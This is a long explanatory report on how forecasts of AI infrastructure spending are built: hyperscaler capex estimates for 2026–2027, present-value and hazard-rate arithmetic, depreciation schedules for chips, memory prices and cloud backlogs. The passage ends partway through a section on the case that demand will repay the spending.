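# How AI investment forecasts depend on assumptions about demand, timelines and potential harm

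## What an AI investment forecast contains

An AI investment forecast estimates how much money companies will spend on the equipment that runs artificial intelligence, or how much that spending will earn. Banks, rating agencies and market researchers publish these forecasts, and their totals vary widely. In *Tracking Trillions*, a paper from Goldman Sachs's research institute, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) cite a range of $4 trillion to $8 trillion for the next five years. The range is wide partly because forecasters disagree about the future and partly because they measure different things under similar names.

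Most of the money is capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets. For AI, these are chips, the data centers that house them, and power supply. The central item is the accelerator, a processor built for AI computation. Nvidia, the largest maker, sells systems with 72 accelerators in one rack. Accelerators are used for training and inference. Training builds a model, the program at the core of an AI product, by adjusting it against large amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model for users. Developers pay for training long before customers pay them, so the balance between training and inference affects when revenue arrives. Lee and Greenbaum think this balance has little effect on how much equipment the industry needs.

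How long the equipment lasts matters much more. An asset's useful life is the number of years it earns enough to be worth running. Lee and Greenbaum give four to six years as the usual estimate for accelerators, while owners typically write off data center buildings over about 20 years and power equipment often over 25 or more. The period over which a company writes off an asset can differ from the asset's useful life. Suppose a company buys an accelerator for $50,000 and writes off $10,000 a year for five years. If newer chips do the same work so cheaply that the company retires this one after three years, $20,000 of its cost has not yet been written off.

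### Spending in 2026 and 2027

The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centers. In late October 2026, four of them, Amazon, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft and Meta, expected to spend $720–740 billion on capex in the calendar year. Fitzgerald (2026) compiled that total in *Follow the CAPEX* from the companies' guidance: about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. In January, their guidance had added up to a little over $640 billion. The 2026 total is nearly three times the 2024 level, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*.

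For 2027, the companies have so far mostly described their spending plans without giving figures. Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly" and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". The published figures therefore come from stock analysts. The most quoted is the consensus estimate, the average of the forecasts that analysts publish for a company. 观点网's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies put the 2027 consensus for the same four companies at $1.04 trillion on November 5. That is about two-fifths more than in 2026. Jefferies columnist Christopher Wood doubts that the rise will continue so smoothly and thinks the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause. The bank's note also cites lenders' growing wariness of AI projects.

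Larger totals for 2027 usually cover more companies:

- Goldman Sachs strategists expect the five largest US hyperscalers to spend $1.2 trillion, against a consensus of $1.1 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026).
- S&P Global Ratings counts six companies, adding Oracle and SpaceX to the original four, and expects more than $1.3 trillion, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026).
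- The research firm TrendForce counts nine: the original four, Oracle, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Its forecast is $957 billion for 2026 and over $1.5 trillion for 2027, as Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* sets out.
- Goldman's economists estimate AI investment by all companies worldwide, at $1.1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in 2027, figures that appear in EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

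Headline forecasts for next year differ by more than $700 billion, mostly because they cover different companies. The clearest disagreement about the same companies is between Goldman's strategists and the consensus, at about $100 billion.

Capex and AI investment are different quantities, even for a fixed list of companies. In August, the consensus forecast for US hyperscalers' 2026 capex was $794 billion. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) explains that this figure was about $200 billion too low as a measure of AI investment worldwide and about $200 billion too high as a measure of AI investment within the United States. The figure left out private and foreign companies, and it included the hyperscalers' spending abroad and on things other than AI. The choice of measure can therefore affect a forecast more than any view about AI.

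A series from the asset manager Vanguard, labelled only as hyperscaler capex, rises from $97 billion in 2020 to $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The consensus in the same series is between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, so analysts on average expect spending to rise again in 2027 and then level off.

### Three questions behind the figures

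All these figures concern how much companies will spend, which this report calls the spending question. It often obscures two other questions. The profit question is how much spending would earn a profit for those who pay for it. The social question is how much spending would be good for society as a whole, including people who neither make nor finance the product.

Estimates of what companies will spend on AI, what spending would be profitable, and what spending would be best for society are easily confused. Suppose one analyst predicts that hyperscalers will spend $1 trillion next year, and a second writes that no more than $600 billion could pay for itself. A third might argue that the best amount for society is $400 billion, because of the damage AI may cause, or $1.5 trillion, because users gain far more from AI than they pay for it. These claims are compatible, though a newspaper could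 present them as competing forecasts. Companies can spend a trillion dollars on capacity that customers turn out not to want, and they can profit from products that leave other people worse off.

Some published forecasts contain answers to two of the questions. The Goldman strategists who expect $1.2 trillion of spending in 2027 also calculated that breaking even would take about $300 billion of AI revenue a year over the next few years, as 东方财富网 reported. The revenue figure is a condition for breaking even rather than a prediction, and spending could reach $1.2 trillion without that condition being met. *Tracking Trillions* separates spending from revenue even more strictly. Its baseline of $765 billion for 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion in 2031, is based on analysts' estimates of Nvidia's sales and the buildings and power that so many chips would need. Lee and Greenbaum state that they do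 not attempt to forecast demand, so their total is not evidence that customers will pay.

Current results do not settle the profit question either. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). That is good evidence of demand for Microsoft's current capacity at current prices, but weaker evidence of demand for capacity that will open in 2028. The free cash flow of the four large companies (the cash their businesses generate minus capex) fell by 70% in a year, to about $62 billion over the latest twelve months, by Fitzgerald's count. S&P expects its six companies to have negative cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Negative cash flow is not the same as a loss, because companies pay for equipment before they earn income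 from it, but it does mean that their profit on this spending depends on income that has yet to arrive.

### From yearly income to present value

To compare money spent today with income that comes later, investors calculate a present value: what a stream of future income is worth now, after discounting for delay and risk. At a discount rate of 10%, a payment of 110 due in one year is worth 100 today, because 100 invested at 10% would grow to 110. The value of an AI investment is then

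PV = Σ R(t) × (1 − h)^t / (1 + r)^t

where the sum runs over the years t in which the equipment works. R(t) is the income of year t after running costs such as electricity and staff, and r is the discount rate. The remaining term, h, is the hazard rate: the yearly probability of an event that ends the income for good, such as a government halt or a catastrophe. The factor (1 − h)^t is the chance that no such event has happened by year t. With a hazard rate of 5%, the income has a 77% chance of surviving five years. Many investors fold such dangers into a higher r instead. Either method can work, but a forecaster who uses both for the same danger counts it twice.

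In this invented example, a firm can buy chips for 100. They earn 30 a year for five years and are then worthless. The discount rate is 10% and the hazard rate is zero. The five payments total 150, but their present values (27.3, 24.8, 22.5, 20.5 and 18.6) total 113.7. The chips are worth 13.7 more than they cost, so the firm should buy them. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Present value | Gain or loss after the cost of 100 |
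|---|---|---|
| Original case | 113.7 | +13.7 |
| Demand 20% lower, so income is 24 a year | 91.0 | −9.0 |
| Income starts a year late and the chips still expire after year five | 86.5 | −13.5 |
| Hazard rate of 5% a year | 98.7 | −1.3 |
| Useful life of four years | 95.1 | −4.9 |
| Useful life of six years | 130.7 | +30.7 |

The margin is thin. A drop in income of just over 12% would erase the gain, and so would a hazard rate of about 4.5%. The demand row is also optimistic, because it assumes that running costs fall along with sales. If the 30 in annual income were 40 in sales minus 10 in fixed costs, a 20% fall in sales would leave 22 a year, and the chips would be worth only 83.4.

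Of the three setbacks to demand, timing and survival, the delay reduces the chips' value the most, because chips have a short life. If they could sit idle without aging and then earn for five full years, a year's delay would reduce their value only to 103.4, and the purchase would still be profitable. But chips become obsolete even while they sit idle for lack of a grid connection or customers, so an investor can be right about how much AI will eventually earn and still lose money by buying chips too early. Investment forecasts therefore depend heavily on timelines, the estimates of when AI will reach given abilities and when people will widely use them.

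Setbacks also compound. Lower demand, a late start and a 5% hazard rate together reduce the value of the same chips to 58.2, about half the original figure. Two forecasters who differ modestly on each of several assumptions can therefore reach very different totals.

The investor's calculation leaves out harms and benefits to people outside the firm. Suppose the chips in the original case also cause outsiders an expected harm of 20 in present value, which economists call an external cost. It might be certain damage of 20 or a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage of 20,000. The investor still values the chips at 113.7, and the firm still buys them, because someone else bears the harm. Their value to society is 93.7, less than the 100 they cost, so the purchase gains the firm 13.7 but leaves society 6.3 worse off. If users would have paid 10 more than they were charged, that benefit raises the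 value to society to 103.7, and the purchase is worthwhile for society again.

Harm can enter a forecast as lost income for the firm or as injury to outsiders, and the two don't always occur together. A catastrophe that destroys the firm along with much else causes both. A government order to stop running the chips also ends the firm's income, so it looks the same to the investor, but it may spare outsiders the injury.

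People read AI forecasts for different purposes. Readers interested in investment want to know what return the spending will earn for those who pay for it, so they concentrate on income, costs, delay and the discount rate. Readers interested in safety want to know how the forecast development would affect everyone, including through harms that are unlikely but very large. The same person can be optimistic about returns and pessimistic about safety, or the reverse. Someone who expects AI to do most office work within a few years has reason to predict enormous revenue, and may also fear that such capable systems would cause a catastrophe. That person might forecast more spending than any bank does and wish for much less of it. Someone who expects AI to remain mediocre can predict heavy losses for investors and see little danger to anybody else.

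## How analysts calculate AI capital spending

Analysts forecast world spending on AI equipment from figures that are easier to observe or estimate. Four common starting points are chipmakers' sales, the computing capacity that customers may need, the size of earlier investment booms, and the largest buyers' plans. In each case, one or two assumptions largely determine the result.

### From chip sales

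In a paper published in spring 2026, Lee and Greenbaum start with Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's data center revenue as of March 3 and assume that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing equipment. This gives $494 billion of equipment spending for 2026, which implies Nvidia revenue of about $370 billion. They then estimate the cost of housing and powering that many chips.

The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Lee and Greenbaum price an accelerator of Nvidia's Rubin generation at $80,500, including its share of the server around it, and assume that it draws 3 kilowatts. They also assume that 15% of the space needed in 2026 already exists and costs nothing extra. These notes are enough to rebuild their figures for the year:

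| Step | Calculation | Result | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | $494 billion ÷ $80,500 | 6.1 million | not given |
| Electricity they draw | 6.1 million × 3 kW | 18.4 GW | not given |
| Share at new sites | 18.4 GW × 85% | 15.6 GW | not given |
| Data centers | 15.6 GW × $15 million per MW | $235 billion | $232 billion |
| Power supply | 15.6 GW × $2,500 per kW | $39 billion | $39 billion |

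The published figures, including chips, total $765 billion. For 2031, Lee and Greenbaum assume that 30% of the space already exists, and the same steps give $441 billion for data centers, which is also close to the published $436 billion.

The calculation does not seem to use one assumption listed in the notes, a multiplier of 1.2 for cooling and other overhead. This multiplier means that a data center draws 20% more electricity than its computers do. The rebuilt figures match without it, perhaps because the 3 kilowatts already include cooling. If they don't, applying the multiplier to both buildings and power would add about $500 billion to the six-year total.

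That total is $7.6 trillion for 2026 to 2031, with yearly spending rising to $1.64 trillion. Almost all of it is derived from estimates of Nvidia's sales. In 2026, each dollar spent on chips is accompanied by 55 cents of spending on buildings and power, so an error in the chip figure also changes the estimate for those. The total also depends on Nvidia's assumed share of equipment spending. If that share were 65% instead of 75%, the same Nvidia revenue would imply a 2026 total of about $883 billion.

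A higher chip price lowers the estimate of total spending if Nvidia's revenue stays the same. At $100,000 per accelerator, that revenue corresponds to 4.9 million accelerators, which need fewer buildings and less power, so the total falls to about $715 billion. In practice, analysts would probably raise their revenue estimates if prices rose, but the example shows that forecasts based on the same sales can imply quite different amounts of physical equipment.

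### From demand for computing capacity

A second approach begins with how much capacity the world will need and multiplies it by the cost of building it. McKinsey's *The cost of compute*, which the consulting firm published in April 2025, contains three scenarios for AI data centers built between 2025 and 2030:

| Scenario | Capacity added | Capital spending | Spending per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained demand | 78 GW | $3.7 trillion | $47 billion |
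| Continued growth | 125 GW | $5.2 trillion | $42 billion |
| Accelerated demand | 205 GW | $7.9 trillion | $39 billion |

The last column divides spending by capacity. McKinsey's middle scenario and the Goldman paper's 2026 figures both come to about $42 billion per gigawatt, although McKinsey starts from customers' needs and the Goldman paper from a supplier's sales. Computing hardware costs about $25 billion per gigawatt in McKinsey's middle scenario and about $27 billion in Lee and Greenbaum's calculation. The two also imply similar amounts of construction. At $15 million per megawatt, Lee and Greenbaum's $2.1 trillion for data centers would pay for 143 GW at new sites, slightly more than in McKinsey's middle scenario, although their period begins and ends a year later.

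In this approach, the spending forecast depends mostly on the capacity estimate. McKinsey's estimates span a range of more than $4 trillion, mainly because it is uncertain how many gigawatts customers will want. The cost of each gigawatt varies much less. Demand is uncertain because businesses may or may not find valuable uses for AI, and because engineers may find ways to do the same work with less computing. As an example of such efficiency gains, McKinsey cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported cutting training costs about 18-fold and inference costs about 36-fold compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. McKinsey expected extra experimentation and training to offset such savings, which assumes that buyers respond to lower prices by using more computing.

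McKinsey's $5.2 trillion figure covers construction, power, cooling and computing hardware for AI. It excludes $1.5 trillion for ordinary computing, as well as investment by data center operators and AI developers that McKinsey could not separate from their research budgets. McKinsey therefore thought the figure was probably too low.

These scenarios are now mainly of historical interest. McKinsey wrote that investment was lagging behind demand and that chief executives hesitated to build as much as they could. If the Goldman economists' estimates reported by EconoTimes are right, worldwide AI investment in 2026 and 2027 alone will equal more than half of McKinsey's middle total and over three-quarters of its low one. Equipment has also become more expensive, so spending can exceed what a scenario projected even when construction does not.

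### From past booms and available finance

*AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元* (龙, 2026) describes a forecast that Ryan Hammond of Goldman Sachs made on June 12, 2026. Hammond estimated what hyperscalers would spend in 2027 if the additional investment in AI infrastructure reached 2–3% of gross domestic product (GDP), as in the booms that built railways and the car industry. This method does not directly use chip sales or customers' needs. He arrived at about $1.1 trillion, 45% more than in 2026. The consensus estimate at the time was $920 billion.

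One way to get from those percentages to $1.1 trillion is to start with figures Goldman Sachs published in August. Its economists equated $581 billion of US AI investment with 1.8% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. Two to three percent of that is $650–970 billion. The hyperscalers spent $159 billion in 2022, before the AI boom, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Adding that gives roughly $800 billion to $1.13 trillion, so Hammond's base case would be near the top of the range.

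With this method, the forecast depends mainly on which past boom the analyst chooses. The August analysis gives a wider range for the peaks of earlier technology booms, 2–5% of GDP. Each percentage point of US GDP is about $320 billion, so an analyst who picks a boom that peaked at 5% can justify a forecast hundreds of billions of dollars higher than one based on a 3% peak. Comparing hyperscalers' total spending with US GDP also creates a mismatch, because they spend part of the money abroad. The August estimate for AI investment inside the United States in 2027 is 2.5% of GDP.

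Past booms do not set a firm limit either. In an earlier analysis, Hammond's team at Goldman Sachs calculated that hyperscaler capex would need to reach $700 billion in 2026 to match the peak of the late-1990s telecom boom. By October, four companies alone planned to exceed that figure.

Hammond's higher case for 2027, $1.4 trillion, is instead the sum of what hyperscalers could pay from their own cash flow and what the market for investment-grade bonds (the debt of financially strong companies) could absorb. This is an estimate of how much the companies could finance, which may be more than they want to spend. The limit also depends partly on demand, because lenders can quickly reduce it if they begin to doubt that customers will come. In an earlier analysis, the team judged supply bottlenecks and investors' appetite more likely to hold back spending than the companies' cash or balance sheets.

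By September, the consensus for 2027 had risen to Hammond's base case, and Goldman had raised its forecast by another $100 billion. The new forecast covers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta, which Goldman expected to spend $800 billion in 2026. Goldman also warned that financing needs and limited infrastructure could slow further growth, as 新浪财经 (2026) reported.

### From company plans and supply chains

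The most direct method is to add up what the big buyers plan to spend and adjust the sum using information from their suppliers. TrendForce does this for nine American and Chinese companies. In May, its *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) put their 2026 spending at about $830 billion, after several of the American companies had raised their guidance. By October, TrendForce's estimate had risen to $957 billion.

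Company guidance is good evidence for the next few months, because firms have already placed many of their orders. It is much weaker evidence for the following year, for which most of the nine companies have published no figure. TrendForce has to estimate 2027 growth from orders, production and prices in the supply chain. In August, it expected spending to grow by nearly 50%, to about $1.3 trillion. In October, it raised its forecast to 60% growth and a total of more than $1.5 trillion.

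金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026) gives three main reasons for the higher growth rate. TrendForce expects complete servers to cost more, shortages are pushing up the prices suppliers quote for components, and some suppliers want payment in advance to guarantee delivery. On a 2026 base of $957 billion, the ten extra percentage points amount to about $96 billion. All three factors could raise spending in 2027 without the companies installing more servers, because the first two would make the same equipment more expensive and the third would move payments from a later year into 2027.

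Analysts can also build a worldwide estimate from company accounts, but the figures need a good deal of adjustment. Goldman Sachs' economists subtract each US hyperscaler's 2022 capex and count the rest as AI investment, because they believe nearly all growth since then has gone to AI. They add private firms, using media reports, and foreign companies exposed to the AI industry. Where they can, they remove finance leases, since another company may already have counted the same hardware. In August, this method gave an estimate of about $1 trillion for 2026. The economists checked it against the extra profits of AI suppliers and against official investment and trade data, and both gave nearly the same amount.

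That is still well above Lee and Greenbaum's estimate of $765 billion for the same year, from the same bank. The broader estimate includes investment by many companies exposed to AI, whereas Lee and Greenbaum count only chips, data centers and power supply.

### Why more dollars need not mean more computing power

TrendForce's October figures let analysts separate the effects of price and quantity on AI server sales. TrendForce expects the value of AI servers sold to rise about 92%, from $479 billion in 2026 to almost $920 billion in 2027, and the number shipped to rise almost 36%. The average value of a server would therefore rise about 41%. If prices and designs stayed the same, the extra servers would add about $170 billion to sales. The other $270 billion or so would come from higher prices or more elaborate designs.

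IDC, another market research firm, reports the same pattern for servers of all kinds. Its *Servers Market Insights* forecasts 54% growth in revenue for 2026 but only about 12% growth in shipments, and attributes most of the difference to richer configurations and higher component costs. Buyers may get more computing from a richer configuration, which can contain more or faster processors, but not from paying a higher price for the same memory chip.

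Memory prices have risen most. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that contract prices for server DRAM, a computer's working memory, rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and would rise about another 270% in 2026. For the solid-state drives that store data, the corresponding increases are about 35% and 235%. Suppose a server costs 100, of which 20 is memory. If the price of memory triples and nothing else changes, the server costs 140, and a company that increases its capex by 40% can buy only as many servers as before.

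The size of the effect is harder to establish. TrendForce put memory at 47% of the cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It forecast in August that their capex would be about $1.3 trillion in 2027, so memory would take nearly $900 billion. Gartner (2026) expects memory sales to all customers worldwide, including phone and computer makers, to reach $837 billion in 2026 and pass $1 trillion in 2027. The nine companies would have to buy most of the world's memory. The 68% is also hard to reconcile with Lee and Greenbaum's figures, in which buildings and power take about 35% of spending in 2027. The two shares add up to about 103% of the budget, which leaves nothing for processors. The rise in memory prices is well documented, but the 68% is probably too high.

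Lee and Greenbaum think memory has little effect on the long-run total. They found that raising or lowering the memory in each chip by 25% or more changed their $7.6 trillion total only modestly, and they expect new factories to bring prices back down. Their estimate could be right for 2031 but still too low for 2027. They tested changes in the amount of memory per chip, whereas TrendForce forecasts that memory prices will more than triple in a year. IDC expects memory prices to keep rising until at least the second half of 2027. Baron Fung of the research firm Dell'Oro, quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026), also considers memory and storage prices a major cause of this year's growth in data center capex.

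Higher spending sometimes means more machines. Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled in the year to July 2026, which the company attributed mainly to selling more units and partly to higher prices, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). But the number of machines is an imperfect measure of computing power, since a new server can do much more work than an old one. Computing power can therefore grow faster than spending when new designs arrive at stable prices, and more slowly when a shortage raises the price of parts.

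Suppliers' margins also affect how much computing a dollar of capital spending buys. Nvidia's gross margin on data center accelerators is about 75%, so the direct cost of making them is about a quarter of what customers pay. This gives buyers a strong reason to design their own chips. If they succeed, the same budget will buy more computing. Whether they then spend less depends on how much more computing they want at the lower price.

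### How long chips last

Depreciation is the yearly write-off of an asset. Under the usual straight-line method, it is the purchase price divided by the asset's estimated useful life. Management makes that estimate, which can change reported profit a great deal.

The chips from the earlier example cost 100 and earn 30 a year for five years. In the first year, the company reports an expense of 33.3 and a loss of 3.3 with a three-year schedule, a profit of 10 with a five-year schedule, and a profit of 15.7 with a seven-year schedule. The cash is the same in all three cases, and so is the total profit of 50 over the chips' life. The seven-year schedule only delays part of the expense, because the company must write off the remaining 28.6 at once when the chips stop earning after year five.

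Lee and Greenbaum applied depreciation schedules of three to seven years to the $5.1 trillion of computing equipment in their forecast. The last column shows how much of the cost companies would not yet have written off by the end of 2031.

| Useful life | Depreciation in 2026 ($ billion) | Depreciation in 2031 ($ billion) | Total, 2026–2031 ($ billion) | Still to write off ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
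| 3 years | 165 | 1,045 | 3,989 | 1,109 |
| 4 years | 124 | 986 | 3,482 | 1,616 |
| 5 years | 99 | 921 | 3,017 | 2,081 |
| 6 years | 82 | 850 | 2,597 | 2,501 |
| 7 years | 71 | 728 | 2,226 | 2,872 |

Depreciating assets over three years instead of seven adds almost $1.8 trillion to the industry's expenses over the period. The proportional increase is largest at the beginning, when the shorter life more than doubles the yearly expense. A fast-growing industry can therefore report healthy profits for some years using a depreciation schedule that later proves too long.

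Lee and Greenbaum call the useful life of chips the most influential variable in the scale of the investment. Their published calculation does not quite demonstrate this, because it bases purchases on estimates of Nvidia's sales, so the total stays at $5.1 trillion however long the chips last. A longer useful life instead increases the number of chips still working. At a constant price per chip, the industry would have about 39 million accelerators in service at the end of 2031 if each lasted three years, and about 63 million if each lasted seven.

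The useful life of equipment affects spending if companies want to maintain a fleet of a given size. Replacing equipment worth $3 trillion costs $1 trillion a year if it lasts three years, $600 billion if it lasts five, and about $430 billion if it lasts seven. A forecaster who starts from required capacity, as McKinsey did, has to assume how often companies will replace it, and this assumption matters more over longer forecast periods.

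Lee and Greenbaum report that many analysts doubt that companies write off their chips quickly enough on the usual schedules of four to six years. Nvidia now releases a new design every year, and each does much more work per dollar than the last, so a chip that still works may earn little by its fourth year. On this view, reported profits are too high today and large write-offs will follow.

The best evidence that AI chips have long useful lives is what customers pay to rent old ones. Lee and Greenbaum find that rents for Nvidia's A100 and H100, two older models, are still high enough to suggest useful lives of five or six years or more. Owners can move such chips to less demanding work, including some kinds of inference and producing artificial training data. Because the owner has already paid for the chip, it is worth running whenever the rent exceeds the cost of electricity and upkeep,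 even if a newer chip is far better.

But high rents can also result from a shortage. When customers can't get new chips, they will pay well for old ones, and Lee and Greenbaum acknowledge that the current shortage of capacity could explain the prices. Goldman Sachs' economists use rental prices as one indicator of whether the investment boom is about to slow. In August, all of their indicators were near the top of their range since 2022. Rents in a tight market are therefore weak evidence of what a five-year-old chip will earn once supply has caught up. If rents for older models hold up then, the longer schedules will look reasonable.

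A shortage of chips can extend an old chip's useful life, but a shortage of electricity can shorten it. Suppose an old chip rents for $1 an hour and draws one kilowatt, which costs 8 cents an hour. The owner keeps 92 cents. A new chip rents for $6 an hour, draws two kilowatts, and costs $3 an hour when its purchase price is spread over its life. After electricity and the purchase price, it earns $2.84 an hour, or $1.42 per kilowatt. An owner with spare power would run both chips. At a site that has reached the limit of its grid connection, the owner would earn more by replacing two working old chips with one new one. A chip's useful life therefore depends partly on how much power is available where it is installed.

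### The cost of buildings and the effect of delays

Ordinary cloud data centers used to cost roughly $10 million per megawatt. For the next generation of AI data centers, Lee and Greenbaum give a common range of $15–20 million. The main reason for the increase is that each rack of servers draws more power. A rack in an ordinary data center draws 5–15 kilowatts, while racks of Nvidia's Blackwell generation draw about 130–200. Lee and Greenbaum expect the next designs to draw more than 500. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so the buildings need liquid cooling. They also need heavier electrical equipment and more backup systems.

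In the forecast, each additional $2 million in data center cost per megawatt adds about $286 billion over six years. Raising the cost from $11 million to $19 million per megawatt would raise data center spending from $1.6 trillion to $2.7 trillion, and total spending from about $7.0 trillion to $8.2 trillion. That increase is large, but smaller than the gap between McKinsey's low and high estimates of demand.

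Rapid changes in chips could also shorten the long useful life of the buildings. Developers now find that some sites designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the newest accelerators. The price per megawatt understates the cost of a building that needs an expensive refit after five years. Lee and Greenbaum treat this as a risk but do not add it to their total.

Power supply accounts for $358 billion over six years, less than 5% of Lee and Greenbaum's total, so even if its cost doubled, the total would rise only to about $8 trillion. But it can still delay everything else. Analysts at Goldman Sachs project that data centers' share of peak summer electricity demand in the United States will rise from 4.1% in 2025 to 5.3% in 2026 and 8.5% in 2027, though they warn that delays and cancellations could leave less capacity in operation. Builders also wait for permits, skilled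 workers, transformers and turbines. In *Global server demand is set to stay strong through 2027*, Tu (2026) describes tight server supply chains, with rising prices and longer delivery times.

Delays have little effect on most spending totals. Lee and Greenbaum assume that projects slip but that companies eventually build them all. Some work-arounds raise spending, as when a developer installs its own generators because the grid connection is late. Delays are still expensive for investors, because equipment loses value whether or not it is running. Depreciated over five years, the $494 billion of equipment in the 2026 forecast loses about $8 billion of book value a month. If a tenth of it waited a year for electricity, that tenth would lose about $10 billion before earning any revenue.

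Delays can reduce spending if they last long enough to change investors' minds. Lee and Greenbaum describe a scenario in which many projects stall at once, lenders begin to question whether revenue will arrive in time, and companies postpone or shrink their next round of construction. They considered the industry closer to their milder case in the spring, but added that "the buffer is not wide".

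### How the methods treat demand and catastrophe

All four methods depend on demand, but none forecasts it from the behavior of AI's final customers. Lee and Greenbaum assume the demand implied by estimates of Nvidia's sales. McKinsey considers three levels of demand without assigning them probabilities. Hammond assumes that AI will resemble earlier technologies that attracted enormous investment, and TrendForce relies on the buyers' own expectations. If hyperscalers have misjudged what their customers will want in 2028, forecasts based on their plans contain the same error.

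The methods are also less independent than they look. Stock analysts who estimate Nvidia's sales pay close attention to the hyperscalers' spending plans, and TrendForce adds up many of the same plans. If a forecast based on chip sales agrees with one based on company guidance, the agreement is only weak evidence for either, because both may rely on statements from the same executives.

None of the four includes an explicit term for catastrophic harm, such as the hazard rate in the present-value formula. The risks they cover are more ordinary. Lee and Greenbaum mainly cite obsolete chips, costly buildings, bottlenecks and a breakthrough that would sharply reduce the need for computing. McKinsey lists technological disruption, supply constraints and geopolitical tension, and says regulation could slow development. According to 龙, Hammond warns of slower capex growth, volatile share prices and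 doubts about whether earnings will last. TrendForce explains its October forecast in terms of prices, shortages and the timing of payments.

The inputs may still reflect some fear of catastrophe, for instance through a cautious sales estimate or a lender's refusal, but nobody could separate it from other kinds of caution. Omitting an explicit risk of catastrophe makes little difference to the forecast for next year's spending unless the risk is very high, but it matters more for distant years. If there were a 5% chance each year, starting in 2027, of an event that permanently ended the spending, expected spending in 2031 would fall from $1.64 trillion to about $1.27 trillion.

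## The case that demand will repay the spending

Spending forecasts mostly take demand for granted, and optimistic investors think the latest company results justify this. They argue that customers have already ordered much of the capacity under construction, that sales are growing faster than the cost of serving customers, and that the largest spenders can fund much of their spending from the cash their businesses generate. They conclude that a company that builds too little will lose more than one that builds too much. Cloud executives, AI developers and bank analysts each make parts of this case. The conclusion depends on the earlier claims. If every sale lost money, for instance, more orders would only increase losses.

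### Orders ahead of capacity

Executives at the three largest cloud companies say they could sell more computing than they have. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers are "gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon installs capacity (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, gets first use of its computers for research, which can limit near-term cloud sales (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*). Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capex in the September quarter, less than the $50 billion or more it had forecast (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). It attributed the lower spending partly to other firms delivering capacity late.

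Signed contracts are stronger evidence of demand than executives' descriptions of it. A company's backlog is the value of contracted services it has yet to deliver. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release reports a commercial backlog of $677 billion, up 73% in a year. The backlog at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has at least doubled to $578 billion, according to 鲍 (2026) in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Google Cloud's backlog is 3.7 trillion yuan, or somewhat more than $500 billion, according to 王 (2026) in *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿*.

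The AWS backlog equals about three years of sales at the current rate. Pichai says Google plans its capacity two to three years ahead, so orders on this scale give some assurance that customers will use what cloud companies are now building. But Microsoft's figure also includes contracts for ordinary software, and a few AI developers account for a good part of the industry's orders. Microsoft's new commercial orders fell 12% from a year earlier, when one very large Azure contract had raised the total (格隆汇, *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩*, 2026). A backlog that depends so much on single contracts can grow or shrink quickly.

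Customers are also already paying more. The table shows results for the third quarter of 2026. Azure is Microsoft's main cloud platform. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs, including depreciation.

| Cloud business | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth from a year earlier | Growth rate one quarter before | Operating margin | Margin a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
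| AWS | 46.0 | 39% | 37% | 39% | 35% |
| Azure | 33.2 | 48% | 43% | not given | not given |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 82% | 36% | 24% |

All three grew faster than in the previous quarter, which is unusual for businesses of this size. Together they took in about $110 billion, up about $39 billion from a year earlier. Google's growth rate should be treated with some caution, because the company has begun selling systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, for customers' data centers. Most of the revenue from a hardware sale arrives at once, while the revenue from renting out a chip is spread over years. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, called these sales "a meaningful contributor" but said that growth without them was also very strong (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*).

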